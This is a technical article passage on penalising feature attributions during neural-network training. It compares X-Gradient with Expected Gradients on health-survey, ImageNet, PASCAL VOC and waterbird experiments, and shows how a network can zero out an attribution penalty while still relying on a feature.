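over baselines x′ drawn from the training data and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This equals the average of Integrated Gradients over all those baselines, so the credits add up to the output minus the average output on the data. In practice, the user draws k reference samples and computes one gradient for each. With k = 1 a single attribution is very noisy, but Erion and colleagues argue that the errors average out over many training steps, much as they do when a network learns from small batches of data.

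Erion and colleagues tested one reference sample on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar credits. At high levels of image noise, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, though its accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. When they limited the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point, penalising either Expected Gradients or plain gradients brought only modest improvements. In another test, the network predicted how patients' leukaemia cells would respond to drugs, and the penalty encouraged related genes to have similar credits. The penalty improved the predictions with Expected Gradients but not significantly with plain gradients. It also didn't help when they replaced the real network of gene relationships with a random one.

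### The health-survey trial

Hesse and colleagues tested X-Gradient by repeating a third experiment from the same paper. The experiment uses data from a US health survey of 13,000 people, with 118 features per person after one-hot encoding. A small ReLU network predicts whether each person will be alive ten years later. To imitate a shortage of data, each run uses only 100 randomly chosen people for training and another 100 for validation. The results are averages over 200 runs.

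With so few people, a network can easily fit accidental patterns, so the penalty encourages it to rely on a small number of features. It is −2G, where G is the Gini coefficient, familiar as a measure of income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |āᵢ − āⱼ| / (2p × Σᵢ āᵢ).

Here āᵢ is the average absolute credit of feature i, and p is the number of features. G is 0 if all features are equally important and close to 1 if a single feature gets all the credit. A penalty on the total absolute credit would not serve the same purpose, because it can be lower when credit is spread over many features. Erion and colleagues make this point for weights: the penalty is lower when each of p features has weight w/(2p) than when one feature has weight w and the rest have zero, although the second solution is sparser.

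The score was ROC-AUC, called AUROC in the molecule tests, which here measures how well a network ranks survivors above people who died. X-Gradient scored higher than the three other methods that need one gradient: the plain gradient, the gradient of the log output, and Expected Gradients with one reference sample. Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples to match X-Gradient and scored slightly higher with more. Hesse and colleagues attribute this small advantage to X-Gradient's fixed baseline and lack of biases. Removing the biases hardly changed the score of the network trained without a penalty.

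X-Gradient differs from the plain gradient both in multiplying by the input and in using a network without biases. The comparison did not include input times gradient on the network with biases, so it doesn't show how much the conversion to an X-DNN contributed.

The data also suited X-Gradient because Erion and colleagues had standardised the features, so zero represents the average person. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, Expected Gradients with many samples gives each feature a credit of wᵢ times its distance from its average. This equals X-Gradient's credit when the average is zero.

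By contrast, the conditions were difficult for Expected Gradients with one sample, because all 100 people fitted into one batch and training lasted 100 epochs, which left only 100 updates over which to average the noise. Erion and colleagues had used all 100 people as references in their own version of the trial. Some of the noise would not average out even in longer training, because the penalty uses absolute credits. Suppose that two features should have credits of 1 and 0, and that noise adds 1 or −1 to each equally often. The first feature's credit is then 2 or 0, and the second's is 1 or −1. Both have an average absolute credit of 1, so the penalty treats them as equally important.

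The figure of 32 also depends on λ. Hesse and colleagues tuned λ separately for each method, but when they added reference samples they kept the value they had found for one. With further tuning, Expected Gradients might have caught up with fewer samples.

### Time and memory

To estimate the time saved on a large network, Hesse and colleagues measured how long ResNet-50 training steps took on ImageNet, using one Nvidia A100 and a batch size of two.

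| Attribution in the penalty | Time per step | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients, 32 samples | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |
| X-Gradient | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |

At these speeds, 100 epochs would take about six days with X-Gradient and just over two years with Expected Gradients.

Expected Gradients takes 130 times as long as X-Gradient, although it uses only 32 times as many samples. Hesse and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A small part of it arises because X-Gradient reuses the forward pass that the network already needs for its prediction, whereas in the code published by suinleelab, the GitHub account of Erion's research group, Expected Gradients runs separately from that pass. Even so, a step with Expected Gradients consists of an ordinary training step plus 32 attributions, each requiring about as much computation as a whole step with X-Gradient, so the ratio should be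 at most about 33.

Loading the reference photographs could account for the rest. Erion and colleagues avoid extra loading by using the other examples in the batch as references, but this works only if k is smaller than the batch size. With a batch of two and k = 32, each step needs 64 reference photographs. If the computation takes 33 × 0.0086 = 0.28 seconds, 0.84 seconds remain. That is 13 milliseconds per photograph, a plausible time for reading and decoding an image file. A large enough batch would avoid the extra loading but need much more memory. A batch of 33 with 32 references each would need about 170 GB, based on extrapolation from the table, and the A100 in this test had 40 GB.

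The 130-fold saving also assumes that a ResNet-50 needs 32 reference samples. Hesse and colleagues took this number from the health survey and did not check it on photographs. Erion and colleagues had found that one sample was enough for photographs. Training a VGG-16 on images of skin lesions with one sample took almost the same time and memory as training it with a plain gradient penalty. If one sample is enough, X-Gradient would save little time, and its advantage would be an attribution without sampling noise.

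More recent methods still use Integrated Gradients during training. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* approximates the integral with a sum over several steps. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a compact text classifier to match target credits for the words in each sentence. If such a classifier is a transformer, removing its biases would not be enough to make X-Gradient applicable.

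### Guiding image classifiers with boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained image classifiers so that their attributions fell on the right objects. The most successful penalty decreased as the share of positive attribution inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects increased. To limit the computation needed for training, they used Integrated Gradients only on an X-DNN. They compared this network with an ordinary ResNet-50, explained with input times gradient, and a B-cos ResNet-50, explained with its built-in method.

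The table gives the highest share each network reached on the PASCAL VOC photographs with attributions for individual pixels. The F1 score measures how well a network classifies, combining the proportion of predicted labels that are correct with the proportion of true labels that the network predicts.

| Network | Positive attribution inside the box | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.8% | 69.0% |
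| X-DNN | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| B-cos | 71.7% | 79.4% |

The X-DNN had nearly the same F1 score as the ordinary network, but 6.5 percentage points more of its positive attribution fell inside the boxes. The lack of biases may not be the only reason, since the X-DNN also lacks batch normalisation. Some guided X-DNNs did better than the unguided one on both measures, by 7.2 points for the share of attribution inside the boxes and 1.4 points for F1. But many of their heat maps remained noisy, and the B-cos network did much better on both measures.

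Rao and colleagues also applied the penalty to the output of the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet-50, this layer is followed only by an average over positions and one linear layer, so each logit is a linear function of these activations plus a constant. Input times gradient therefore equals Integrated Gradients at this layer with a baseline of zero activations, even in a network with biases. The maps are coarse, but applying the penalty there improved all three types of network.

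These scores use the same attribution method as the training penalty, so they show that the maps changed but not that the networks rely more on the objects. A test with birds provides more independent evidence. In the training photographs, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a network can classify them by the background. The test set includes birds on the opposite background. Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for only 1 per cent of the training images. The table gives the accuracy for waterbirds on land, the group they treat as the hardest.

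| Network | Without guidance | Guided at the input | Guided at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |
| X-DNN | 38.6% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
| B-cos | 43.4% | 56.1% | 53.1% |

Guidance at the input raised the X-DNN's accuracy on this group by 10.6 points but lowered the ordinary network's. X-Gradient therefore provided a useful training signal. However, the X-DNN started so far behind that, even with guidance, it was less accurate than the unguided ordinary network. The best result came from guiding the ordinary network at the last convolutional layer, which requires no conversion to an X-DNN. Results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

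### Satisfying the penalty without dropping the feature

Hesse and colleagues expect a penalty to work better when the attribution reflects the network's behaviour more faithfully. But a successful penalty does not prove that the attribution is faithful. The penalty may improve predictions just by discouraging complicated solutions, and a network can sometimes reduce it without changing its decisions. For example, dividing all the logits by 100 makes the attributions 100 times smaller but doesn't change the predicted class. Erion and colleagues guarded against this in their image experiments by rescaling the attributions before computing the penalty.

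A network can also hide its use of a particular feature. Let m be 1 for men and 0 for women, and suppose that the developer penalises any credit for m. The function

F = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2m)

outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, but input times gradient gives m zero credit in both cases. For men the gradient is zero, and for women m itself is zero. A penalty on Integrated Gradients from zero would detect the problem, because it gives m a credit of 1 for men.

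An X-DNN can't compute this function, but it can evade the penalty in another way. Suppose the data also contain a column c that is 1 for everyone, such as "adult" in a survey of adults. The bias-free network

F = ReLU(c − 2m)

outputs 0 for men and 1 for women. X-Gradient, and therefore Integrated Gradients from zero, gives m zero credit for everyone. The penalty is therefore zero even though the output depends entirely on sex. Training need not arrive at this solution, but the penalty does nothing to prevent it.

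With a woman as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns −1 to m for a man, because only m differs and the output falls from 1 to 0. Expected Gradients uses real people as baselines, so with enough reference samples it would also show the dependence on sex.
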